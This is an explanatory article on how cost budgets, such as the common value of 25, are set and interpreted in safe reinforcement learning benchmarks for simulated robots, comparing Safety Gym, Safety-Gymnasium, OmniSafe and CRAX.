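# How cost budgets are chosen in safe reinforcement learning experiments on robots

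## What is a cost budget, and what does the number measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A policy, the program that controls the robot, receives sensor readings and returns an action. The environment, usually a physics simulator, then advances by one step and returns a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going better. An episode is a run of these steps from a starting position to a reset, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. The method suits problems where behaviour is easier to judge than to produce. For example, it is easier to measure how far a four-legged robot has walked than to work out the joint torques that make it walk.

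A cost budget is the maximum cost that a policy may incur per episode, usually on average. In the most common form of safe reinforcement learning, the environment emits a cost at every step, separate from the reward, to mark unsafe behaviour. A policy trained on reward alone will drive through a danger zone if the short way to the goal leads through it, and the budget is meant to prevent that. Papers also call the budget, *d* for short, the cost limit or the cost threshold. The experimenter normally chooses it before training starts, and this choice determines which trained robots count as safe.

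Much current practice goes back to Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019). A robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box in an arena with forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases and moving obstacles. The default is an indicator cost, which is 1 on any step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. A robot that spends twelve steps inside a forbidden circle and touches a vase on three other steps finishes the episode with a cost of 15.

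### The constrained problem

The standard model for all this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 textbook by Eitan Altman. It is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem plus one or more cost functions, each with its own budget. With a single cost function and episodes of *T* steps, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right]\le d .$$

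Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, the average over all episodes the policy might produce. Episodes differ because layouts and actions vary at random.

Instead of setting a constraint, an experimenter could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell in advance which penalty yields which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A budget states the desired level directly, but someone still has to choose that level. Safety Gym supplies cost functions and leaves the threshold *d* to the system's designer. Ray and colleagues describe *d* as "a human-selected hyperparameter".

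They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the threshold corresponds to that point. This is a claim about harm, and a count of steps inside a painted circle does not show where the saturation point lies, so it has to be determined from other information.

### How the budget steers training

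Most of the experiments in this literature enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a penalty weight on cost that training itself adjusts. For a given λ the policy maximises $J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)$. After each batch of episodes the multiplier moves:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\bigr),$$

where η is a step size. In PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used baseline that adds this rule to the standard training algorithm PPO, $J_c$ is the plain mean of the episode totals in the latest batch, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) writes it out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation.

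Take a budget of 25, a step size of 0.01 and a multiplier that starts at zero. The costs below are invented for illustration.

| Update | Mean episode cost | Cost minus budget | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | +40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Before the first update, an unsafe step carries no penalty. After it, each unit of cost subtracts 0.4 from the reward, and the policy begins to avoid hazards. By the third batch, the cost has dropped below the budget, so the penalty per unit of cost decreases and the policy can take somewhat more risk to gain reward.

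The budget affects the policy's training only through the multiplier λ. With a budget of 50, the first update would have produced a multiplier of 0.15 instead of 0.40. With a budget of 70, the multiplier would have stayed at zero, and the robot would have kept training exactly like an unconstrained baseline, a policy that learns from reward alone. A budget changes what the robot learns only if the unconstrained baseline would exceed it, and such a budget is called binding.

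While λ is above zero, it stops changing only when the cost equals the budget, so a binding budget works more like a target than an upper limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a simple rolling robot to reach goals among hazards under a budget of 25 in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. Unconstrained PPO finished with a mean episode cost of 100.4, while PPO-Lagrangian finished at 24.9 with slightly less reward (34.3 against 36.6). On the next difficulty level of the same task, however, PPO-Lagrangian finished far below the budget, at 7.3, and got much less reward than the only two other methods that stayed within the budget.

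*SafeDiSTL* (2026) calls the update rule an idealised template that practical algorithms modify. The multiplier reacts to measured cost, so it can lag behind the policy when measurements arrive late, and cost can then oscillate around the budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out to reduce this lag.

Methods without a multiplier also depend on the cost estimate. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, used one such method, constrained policy optimisation, to train a robot in 2,000 parallel simulations with a cost limit of 25. The final cost averaged 55 when the algorithm had to reuse the cost of the last completed episode, 27 when it had a fresh estimate at every update, and 14 when it also used a statistical safety margin. Because *d* was 25 in all three cases, readers cannot infer the robot's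 actual cost from the budget in a table of settings.

### The per-step limit and the budget

An experimenter who wants a robot to run, but not too fast, chooses two numbers. The first is the per-step limit, a speed set in the cost function above which a step counts as costly. The second is the budget, which limits the total cost over an episode.

Suppose the speed limit is 2.0 metres per second, the cost is an indicator cost and the budget is 25. In a typical episode of 1,000 steps, the robot runs at between 2.0 and 2.2 metres per second for 40 steps and above 2.2 for another 20. Its cost is 60, so it violates the constraint. The experimenter can make the same behaviour satisfy the constraint either by raising the speed limit to 2.2, which lowers the cost to 20, or by raising the budget to 60.

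The higher speed limit lets the robot run at 2.2 metres per second for the whole episode, whereas the higher budget lets it spend 60 steps at any speed. The budget allows this because an indicator cost is the same however far the robot exceeds the limit.

Both numbers appear in the velocity tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, and in CRAX's adaptations of those tasks. In CRAX, the four-legged Ant has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second on the easiest level, 1.97 on the middle one and 1.31 on the hardest, while the budget stays at 25. In a separate experiment, Tomilin and colleagues keep the tasks the same and change the budget to 15 and 35. Within a few lines, they use "cost threshold" for both the Ant's limit of 2.62 metres per second and the budget of 25, so a reader who sees the phrase in a paper has to check which number it refers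 to.

A third way to loosen the constraint, less visible than the other two, is to lower the weight that cost functions often include. Halving the weight permits the same behavior as doubling the budget.

### What unit is the budget in?

A budget is measured in the unit of whatever the cost function adds up. With indicator costs, a budget of 25 means 25 unsafe steps if the environment counts each unsafe step once, however many hazards are involved. The Safety Gym experiments count this way, so a step on which the robot hits two things at once has a cost of 1, whereas a sum over hazards would make it 2. Other cost functions are graded. In CRAX, the cost of entering a hazard zone can increase with depth, from 0 at the edge to its full weight at the centre. With a weight of 1, a budget of 25 would allow 25 steps at the centre of a zone or 50 steps halfway in.

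The rate of unsafe steps that a budget allows also depends on episode length. Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps and gave the equivalent rate as 0.025 per step, or one unsafe step in forty. Over 200 steps, the same budget allows one in eight. Some papers report normalised cost, which is the episode cost divided by the budget, so any value above 1 is a violation. This puts different budgets on one scale for plotting but doesn't change the underlying units.

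Discounting is the easiest of these to miss. Much of the theory multiplies the cost at step *t* by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less and the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. A steady cost of 0.025 per step over 1,000 steps adds up to 25 without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 it adds up to

$$0.025\times\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99}\approx 2.5 .$$

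The robot's behaviour is identical and the number is ten times smaller.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a general formula for this conversion. For long episodes, the discounted budget is roughly the tolerated rate of unsafe steps divided by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Its experiments use a tolerated rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a budget of 10. Although this number is smaller than Safety Gym's 25, it allows 100 unsafe steps in 1,000, four times as many as Safety Gym's budget does.

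The formula assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly through the episode. When they are not, the discounted total can be badly misleading. In a 1,000-step episode, 25 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of about 22 if they come at the very start, but about 0.001 if they come at the very end. Few people concerned about collisions would see such a large difference between the two episodes.

Lim and Yoo state that the cost limit must be on the same scale as the cost total that the algorithm compares with it. They add that many tasks set the limit as an undiscounted sum, although the usual theory is discounted. In CRAX, for example, Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint as a discounted one that must hold from every starting state, with a discount factor of 0.99. In their experiments, however, they average the undiscounted cost of 128 episodes and call a policy safe if the result is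 below the budget *d* of 25. Under the discounted definition, the same budget would permit a steady 250 unsafe steps in 1,000. The training code also treats the budget as undiscounted, since its updates use the budget divided by the episode length. The mismatch therefore probably doesn't harm their results, but a reader who interpreted *d* using the formula would misjudge how many unsafe steps it permits by a factor of ten.

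Ji and colleagues also define their constraint with discounting, while Ray and colleagues defined theirs without it from the start. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the cost, and its definitions make that difference explicit.

### Limits on something other than the average

A budget on the average says little about any single episode. Consider a policy that incurs no cost in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside a hazard. Its mean cost is exactly 25, so it meets a budget of 25. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint and note that those built on expectations address only "averaged" safety. The main alternatives treat the one-in-forty policy differently:

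- A chance constraint bounds the probability that an episode's total reaches some level; if at most 5 per cent of episodes may reach 25, the policy still passes, because only 2.5 per cent do.
- A bound on conditional value at risk caps the mean cost of the worst fraction of episodes, and for the worst 5 per cent that mean is 500, so the policy fails under any cap below that.
- A bound on every step caps the cost at each moment separately, so 39 clean episodes cannot make up for the bad one.

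The experimenter still has to choose a number for each of these, and the first two need both a cost level and a probability or fraction. Wachi and colleagues also cover a stricter version of the ordinary budget, in which the total cost of an episode must stay within *d* with probability one.

Their survey includes an inequality that connects budgets with probabilities. With indicator costs and no discounting, the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most one episode in twenty contains an unsafe step. A budget of 1 or more allows every episode to contain one. For example, a budget of 25 only guarantees that the probability is at most 25, which is true of every policy.

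Constraints that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward, and Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a constraint based on how much safety the problem requires. In practice, software narrows the choice. They found that the popular open-source libraries mostly implement limits on an episode's total cost, either on average or with probability one.

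## Where did the usual budget of 25 come from?

Researchers often take the size of the budget, as well as the form of the constraint, from the software they use. Several of the field's main benchmarks use a budget of 25, a value that goes back at least to the 2019 Safety Gym paper. In 2017, Joshua Achiam, who co-wrote that paper, was still setting budgets task by task.

### One budget per task

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the algorithm of that name, CPO, and tried it on two kinds of simulated task. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and has to avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged Ant and a simple humanoid, and the budgets appear in an appendix:

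| Task | What costs 1 | Steps per episode | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | A step outside the strip | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | A step outside the strip | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | A step outside the strip | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | Collecting a bomb | 15 | 0.1 |
| Ant-Gather | Collecting a bomb | 500 | 0.2 |

The largest budget is a hundred times the smallest, in large part because the costs count different things. A robot can spend many steps outside a strip, but it collects each bomb only once, so a budget of 0.1 allows one bomb in every ten episodes. Without discounting, the humanoid's budget of 10 allows one unsafe step in a hundred.

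Achiam and colleagues define their constraint with discounting and used a discount factor of 0.995 in all experiments, so a budget of 10 would allow the humanoid about 50 evenly spaced unsafe steps per episode. But on every task except Point-Gather, the algorithm also added to each step's cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This served as a safety margin and made the constraint stricter. The budgets are therefore hard to compare with later ones, even for tasks with 1,000-step episodes.

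Achiam and colleagues give no reason for any of the five values. They did check that the budgets were binding by showing that TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, violated the constraint on these tasks. They also explain how they chose some more technical settings. They searched over three values for one parameter of the cost estimator and tried two learning rates for the multiplier in the rival method. They presumably fitted the budgets to the tasks, but they don't explain how.

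### Safety Gym's single number

In 2019, Ray and colleagues complained that papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made methods difficult to compare. They built Safety Gym to address this. It combines three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) with three robots: the rolling Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each of the nine combinations comes in three levels. Level 0 has no hazards, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, so 18 of the 27 environments contain something to avoid. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

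Safety Gym leaves the threshold to the system's designer. It reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, so a designer could set several thresholds at once, for example allowing some steps inside a forbidden circle but almost no contact with moving obstacles.

For their own experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all the hazards into one indicator cost and set *d* to 25 in every constrained run. They state this value in a paragraph on hyperparameters, between the network sizes and the batch sizes, and give no reason for it. They also warn that they tuned the algorithms' hyperparameters by hand and that better performance may be possible, but they don't discuss whether another budget would have been better.

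The results show that 25 had two properties useful in a benchmark, although nothing in the paper indicates that Ray and colleagues chose it for them. First, it was low enough that unconstrained PPO exceeded it in all 18 environments. This follows from the paper's measure of violation, which divides a method's cost above 25 by unconstrained PPO's cost above 25. PPO averages exactly 1 on this measure, and any environment where it stayed below 25 would have counted as zero and lowered the average. Second, the budget was high enough to leave room for learning, since the Lagrangian methods met it on several Point tasks while still earning a fair amount of reward.

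Averaged over the 18 environments and three random seeds each, the final results were as follows, as percentages of unconstrained PPO's values.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |

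PPO-Lagrangian almost eliminated the excess cost, but it kept only 24 per cent of PPO's return. That figure is an average of 35 per cent with the Point robot, 37 per cent with the Car and zero with Doggo. PPO without constraints taught Doggo to walk well, but all the constrained algorithms struggled to teach it to walk safely, so the Doggo result reflects a failure to learn. The lost return therefore can't all be attributed to the limit of 25 unsafe steps. Because the experiment used only one budget, it doesn't show how much of the loss with the other two robots depended on setting that limit at 25.

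The budget also determined the ranking, because under one of the comparison rules that Ray and colleagues adopt, every agent that violates the constraint ranks below every agent that satisfies it. CPO earned 78 per cent of PPO's return but ranked below PPO-Lagrangian because its cost stayed well above 25. This reversed the 2017 result, in which CPO had enforced its constraints more reliably than a method with a learned multiplier. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder. They had also left out the learned risk estimate that gave CPO its safety margin in 2017.

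The last column of the table doesn't depend on the budget. It includes all cost during training, even cost below the threshold, on the grounds that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's other claim, that further reductions no longer matter once cost is below the threshold. If that were true of 25, there would be little reason to prefer an agent with a cost of 10 to one with a cost of 20.

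### How later libraries took over the number

Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium together with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Their table of settings lists a cost limit of 25.00 for every algorithm, including those in which several agents each control part of one body. The appendix containing the table is meant to give the settings "and their rationales". It explains what happens when the multiplier's initial value or learning rate is too high or too low, but gives no such explanation for the cost limit.

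Ji and colleagues kept the goal, button and push tasks from Safety Gym and added velocity tasks, which set speed limits. They also brought back the Circle task, with the same reward and cost formulas as in 2017. Achiam and colleagues had given the point robot a budget of 5 on Circle and the Ant a budget of 10, but in Safety-Gymnasium both have a budget of 25.

Ji and colleagues also used 25 as the unit for reporting cost, whereas in Safety Gym it was an experimental setting. Their main SafePO tables give normalised cost, so a mean of 25 unsafe steps appears as 1.00. Values above 1 are breaches and appear in grey, and the compliant policy with the most reward appears in green. The tables show only how far each method is from 1, so readers have to look up what 1 stands for.

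OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark documentation of another library, also uses a cost limit of 25.00 for all its safe reinforcement learning results and gives no reason for it. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, so the cost functions are the same, but the limit means something different for some algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian treats 25 as a target for the average cost, and on one of the Car's button tasks it finished with a mean cost of 55.5 and a standard deviation of 89.6. Early-termination methods instead end an episode when its cost uses up the budget, which makes 25 a cap on each episode, a much stricter requirement than a mean. In the same table, the PPO version of this method has a cost of 25.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00 on that task.

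CRAX, the 2026 benchmark from Tomilin and colleagues, carries the number furthest from its original setting. Its default budget is 25 on all eight tasks and at all three difficulty levels. Only some of the costs are still simple indicators:

- In Height, where a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling, the cost grows with the distance by which it exceeds the height limit.
- In Pathway, the cost grows with the square of how far a foot reaches into a hazard, and a fall adds a further charge.
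- In Lift, every forbidden foot on the floor adds to the cost, so a single step can count several times.
- In Goal and Push, costs from different hazards add up, unlike in the Safety Gym experiments.

Episode length varies too, from 200 steps in the reaching task to 2,000 in Push, Pathway and Velocity, so a budget of 25 allows ten times as much average cost per step in the shortest episodes as in the longest. Tomilin and colleagues note that the budget doesn't bind on the easiest level of Height and Pathway.

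They give no reason for 25 either, even though they take unusual care over other choices. To decide how many random seeds to use, they trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks, measured how quickly the uncertainty shrank, and chose ten. They also swept the learning rate, the discount factor and each method's own safety settings.

None of these later projects states that it took its 25 from Safety Gym, but the inference is fairly safe, since Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym, OmniSafe uses Safety-Gymnasium's tasks, and several of CRAX's tasks descend from Safety-Gymnasium. Ji is also the first author of the OmniSafe paper, and most of its other authors worked on Safety-Gymnasium. Given these links, the fact that four benchmarks use the same budget is weak evidence that four groups considered what the budget should be and agreed.

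### Is a shared arbitrary number good enough?

A benchmark needs a budget, and there is a good case for everyone using the same one even if nobody can justify the number. If each group chose its own, a difference between two methods' results could come from the budgets rather than the methods. Ji and colleagues could compare three implementations of CPO, one of them from OpenAI's code, because all three ran with a limit of 25. On one of the Car's goal tasks, the implementations finished with costs of 1.25, 1.63 and 2.49 times the budget. These gaps between programs that are supposed to do the same thing would have been much harder to interpret if each had run with a different budget.

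A fixed budget also prevents researchers from choosing the one that suits their own method. Otherwise, they could usually try several budgets before publication, and readers would not know how many. In Safety Gym, Achiam, who was the lead author of CPO, and his co-authors reported that CPO performed poorly at the common budget of 25. The harder environments and the missing risk estimate probably explain more of that result than the budget does, but the team could more easily have made CPO look better if they had been free to vary the budget from task to task.

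Both arguments support a common budget, but not 25 in particular. A budget of 20 or 40 would work as well if it constrained the algorithms and they could meet it. The arguments also depend on the tasks staying the same. Tomilin and colleagues made several of the tasks they inherited harder. They warn that scores on these tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results, and keeping the budget at 25 does not change that.

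Tomilin and colleagues compared the two benchmarks directly on one task, the Ant's velocity task, which has the same robot and speed limit in both. They set CRAX's episodes to 1,000 steps to put the returns on the same scale, then trained PPO-Lagrangian in each benchmark with a budget of 25. Reward ended near 3,000 in both, and cost fluctuated around the budget. CRAX's velocity episodes last 2,000 steps by default, and at that length the same budget allows only half the rate of unsafe steps.

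The stronger objection to the convention is that people can mistake a default for a safety requirement. Ray and colleagues left the threshold to the system's designer, who would presumably know what the robot is for and what a collision would damage. A benchmark has no such designer, so later projects reused the 25 from the earlier experiments and came to define "safe" by it. In CRAX, a method is called "safe" on a task if its cost is below 25. The safe method with the most reward wins the task, and the summary table reports the percentage of tasks on which each method was safe.

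The easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal task shows that this definition can decide which method wins. FOCOPS, a method that limits how far each update can change the policy, earned more reward there than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 against 34.3), but its mean cost was 25.1 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 24.9. FOCOPS therefore counts as unsafe and PPO-Lagrangian wins the task, although the two policies are about equally dangerous, with costs that differ by only 0.2 per 1,000-step episode. Any threshold will produce close calls, but one based on a known harm would at least give a reason to care which side a method fell on.

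None of these researchers claims that 25 would be acceptable on a real robot. Ji and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to complex safety-critical applications. Tomilin and colleagues note that requirements vary a great deal between uses, so they made the bound adjustable. These caveats make it less likely that anyone has mistaken the default for a safety standard, but they have not changed how the main tables are read. In CRAX's summary, policies are labelled "safe" using the same cut-off for a 200-step reaching task and a 2,000-step walk.

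## Does the same budget allow the same danger on every task?

A budget of 25 barely restricts some robots but rules out almost everything others would do without it. Dividing the budget by the cost of the unconstrained baseline gives the share of that cost a policy may still incur. Ji and colleagues report the normalised cost of PPO, the unconstrained baseline, for each Safety-Gymnasium task, and multiplying that by 25 gives its cost per episode. The last column of the table shows how many of the eight constrained methods they tested finished within the budget.

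| Robot and task (level 1) | PPO's normalised cost | PPO's cost per episode | Share allowed by 25 | Methods within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo, push | 1.31 | 33 | 76% | 6 of 8 |
| Point, goal | 1.93 | 48 | 52% | 4 of 8 |
| Point, button | 6.06 | 152 | 17% | 1 of 8 |
| Car, button | 16.09 | 402 | 6% | 2 of 8 |
| Doggo, circle | 33.14 | 829 | 3% | 2 of 8 |
| Ant, velocity | 38.33 | 958 | 2.6% | 8 of 8 |

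On its push task, Doggo can meet the budget by removing a quarter of PPO's cost. The Ant has to remove 97 per cent, because without a constraint it breaks the speed limit on nearly every step of a 1,000-step episode. (An appendix puts the Ant's cost at 944 instead of 958, which doesn't change the share.)

A budget that allows only a small share can still be easy to meet. All eight methods met the budget on the Ant's task and kept between 38 and 55 per cent of PPO's reward. On the Point's button task, which allows a larger share, only one method met the budget, and it earned essentially no reward. This is probably because the Ant can avoid nearly all cost by running more slowly, whereas a robot pressing buttons has to find a way around obstacles whose positions change every episode.

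The share also depends on how well the baseline learned the task. On the Point's push task, PPO earned a reward of 0.82, while a constrained method called RCPO earned 4.35 and stayed within the budget. PPO had evidently not learned to push the box well, so its cost of 58 is a poor estimate of the cost a capable robot would incur if it ignored safety. Doggo's 76 per cent may have the same problem, since PPO's reward was only 0.90 there.

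### Budgets that do not bind

Some of the budgets in CRAX restrict nothing, because unconstrained PPO already stays within them. Tomilin and colleagues found that it finished with a cost of 20.2 on the easiest level of Height, the low-ceiling task. On Pathway, where a two-legged walker steps around hazards, its cost was 15.0 on the easiest level and 21.8 on the second. On the humanoid's velocity task, however, its cost was 1,153, and a budget of 25 allows only about 2 per cent of that.

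A safe result is not evidence that a constraint method works if a policy trained without regard for cost also counts as safe on that task. The benchmark's summary table still counts these results. PPO, which ignores cost, is "safe" on a quarter of the easiest tasks and wins two tasks outright. PPOSauté, which gives the robot its remaining budget as an input, is safe on three of the eight easiest tasks, including Height and Pathway, where PPO is also safe. On the six tasks where the budget binds, PPOSauté is safe on one, and its costs on the other five range from 46 to 480.

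The training algorithm, as well as the task, can affect whether a budget constrains an agent. SAC, another standard algorithm that ignores cost, exceeded a cost of 25 on the same level of Height where PPO stayed below it.

On Height, PPO-Lagrangian finished with about half of PPO's reward and a third of its cost. This is puzzling because a multiplier that starts at zero should stay there while cost is below the budget, so the two methods should have trained alike. The cause may be that CRAX updates the multiplier using the budget divided by the full episode length. If an episode ended after 200 of its 1,000 steps with a cost of 10, its total would be well below the budget of 25, but its cost per step would be twice the permitted rate. The constraint could then affect training even if no episode's total cost exceeded the budget.

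### What does one unit of cost stand for?

The share measures how far a policy has to depart from the baseline. It doesn't measure how dangerous the remaining 25 units are, which depends on what the robot does to incur each one. According to Safety-Gymnasium's online documentation and the paper by Ji and colleagues, the events that produce cost include:

- moving faster than the speed limit, by any amount;
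- crossing a boundary that has no physical wall;
- entering a hazard zone, which the robot can drive straight through;
- touching a pillar or a fixed wall;
- pressing the wrong button, except in a short grace period after each success.

Under the same budget, 25 steps in contact with a pillar count the same as 25 steps across a painted line, although the contact could wreck a real robot and crossing the line might do no damage.

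Whether hitting a vase incurs a cost depends on the designer's settings. Level 1 of the goal task has one vase, and hitting it incurs no cost, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page. A policy could knock it over in every episode and still finish with a cost of zero. Level 2 has ten vases, and the robot incurs a cost both for touching one and for setting it in motion.

The published descriptions don't make clear how much a step inside a hazard zone costs. In the documentation's formula, the cost grows with depth and equals a weight multiplied by the difference between the zone's radius and the robot's distance from its centre. With a weight of 1 and a radius of 0.2, a step at the centre would cost 0.2, and a budget of 25 would cover 125 such steps. But *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes the costs on these tasks as sums of signals that are each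 0 or 1. Both descriptions can be correct only if the software converts the graded cost to 0 or 1 afterwards, as Safety Gym did by default.

Ji and colleagues criticise the default of restricting the total cost to 0 or 1. They argue that it loses information when several violations happen at once, and that a robot that strikes a vase hard should incur a different cost from one that nudges it. Graded costs probably do give the learning algorithm more information, but they make the budget harder to interpret, because a budget of 25 is no longer a count of anything.

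Even when each unit of cost is exactly one step, a step can last longer for one robot than for another. In CRAX, a step lasts 0.05 seconds for the Ant and 0.008 seconds for Hopper, a one-legged robot. If each step above the speed limit costs 1, a budget of 25 allows the Ant 1.25 seconds of speeding per episode and Hopper 0.2 seconds. At the easiest level, the speed limit is 2.62 metres per second for the Ant and 0.74 for Hopper, so the Ant would cover at least 3.3 metres in that time and Hopper about 15 centimetres.

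These differences undermine some comparisons between tasks. Tomilin and colleagues measure violations during training as the average cost above the budget, divided by the budget. They call the results "directly comparable across environments" because the budget is 25 everywhere. The results do share a scale, but an overshoot of half the budget, or 12.5 units, could be a tenth of a second of speeding for Hopper or more than half a second for Ant. The measure works better for comparing methods on the same task.

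### Policies with the same average

Two policies on the same task can also have equal costs and pose different dangers. Suppose one policy takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while another takes none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Both average 25 per episode, so both meet the budget.

Which policy is worse depends on the kind of harm. If unsafe steps strain a motor that can recover from short overloads but burns out after a hundred steps, only the second policy destroys the robot. If every unsafe step carries the same small chance of a fatal collision, the expected number of fatal collisions is the same for both. If a single unsafe step breaks something valuable, the first policy breaks it in every episode and the second in one episode out of ten.

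Most critics of averages are concerned with the first kind of harm. *SteinGate* (2026), for example, proposes applying a function to each episode's total cost before averaging, so that designers can give high-cost episodes more weight.

Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and took the mean cost of the ten worst, a form of conditional value at risk. They called a policy tail-safe if this mean was at most 25. For five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, the mean was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but most of those policies also failed the ordinary test of average cost, with averages of 47 or more.

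The more informative cases are those in which the average was below 25. Across all their main comparisons, there were three such results on navigation tasks and eight on velocity tasks. In each case the figures are averages over several training runs, and they include results for OQ-SAC, a method Tetteh and Fleming adapted to penalise high predicted costs. Some examples:

| Task | Method | Mean cost | Mean of worst tenth |
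|---|---|---|---|
| Point, push | OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 |
| Point, goal | CPO | 19 | 139 |
| Point, push | SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 |
| Hopper, velocity | PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 | 18 |
| Ant, velocity | SAC-Lagrangian | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The worst-tenth cost was far above 25 in all three navigation results and below 25 in all eight velocity results, although some individual velocity training runs exceeded it. An average within the budget was therefore a fair sign of a moderate tail on the velocity tasks but misleading on the navigation tasks. The velocity averages were also much lower, with none above 7.5, so part of the difference may come from policies that left most of their budget unused.

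Stricter constraints did not remove the danger from the navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods on the Point robot's goal task, including some that penalised the worst episodes directly. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to pass to do its task.

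They also varied the number of hazards while keeping the budget and the penalty weight fixed. The worst-tenth cost was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four and 177 with eight, while reward barely changed. With sixteen hazards, the cost reached 397 and the reward collapsed. Each setting had only one training run, and the result for two hazards did not fit the trend, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

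Their test is partly arbitrary, because it applies the benchmark's budget of 25 to the worst tenth of episodes, and nothing about the tasks makes 25 the right number there either. It is useful mainly because it separates policies that look equal on average.

### How long does a violation last?

Even the full distribution of episode costs doesn't show when the unsafe steps occur. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard zone 25 separate times has the same total cost as one that stays inside the zone for 25 steps in a row. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a metric that distinguishes the two cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). EMCC measures safety during training, when a robot learning in the real world could already do damage.

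For each episode τ in a batch *D*, let $m_\tau$ be the longest unbroken run of costly steps and $\ell_\tau$ the length of the episode. Then

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{\ell_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{MCC}_D\right],$$

where the expectation is an average over the batches collected during training. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training. They also restrict the average to the batches with the highest values, for example the top 10 per cent, to concentrate on the longest violations.

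In a 1,000-step episode, 25 isolated unsafe steps give a value of 0.001, and 25 consecutive ones give 0.025. If the policy with 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten took those steps consecutively, its value would be 0.25 on a batch containing that episode.

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms with a budget of 25 on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and a budget of 5 on Circle2D, a small environment of their own. In Circle2D, a point has 50 steps to get as close as possible to the centre of a circular forbidden region, and the best permitted route runs through a corridor on the far side. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

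On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC, a method that constrains the half of outcomes with the highest cost, both spent 11 per cent of all training steps in violation. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which correspond to unbroken violations of 10 and 25 steps in a 50-step episode. But WCSAC's final policy was safer, with an average cost of almost zero, while CPO's averaged 8.3, which was above the budget. A method can apparently stay in the forbidden region for long stretches while learning and still end up with a safe policy.

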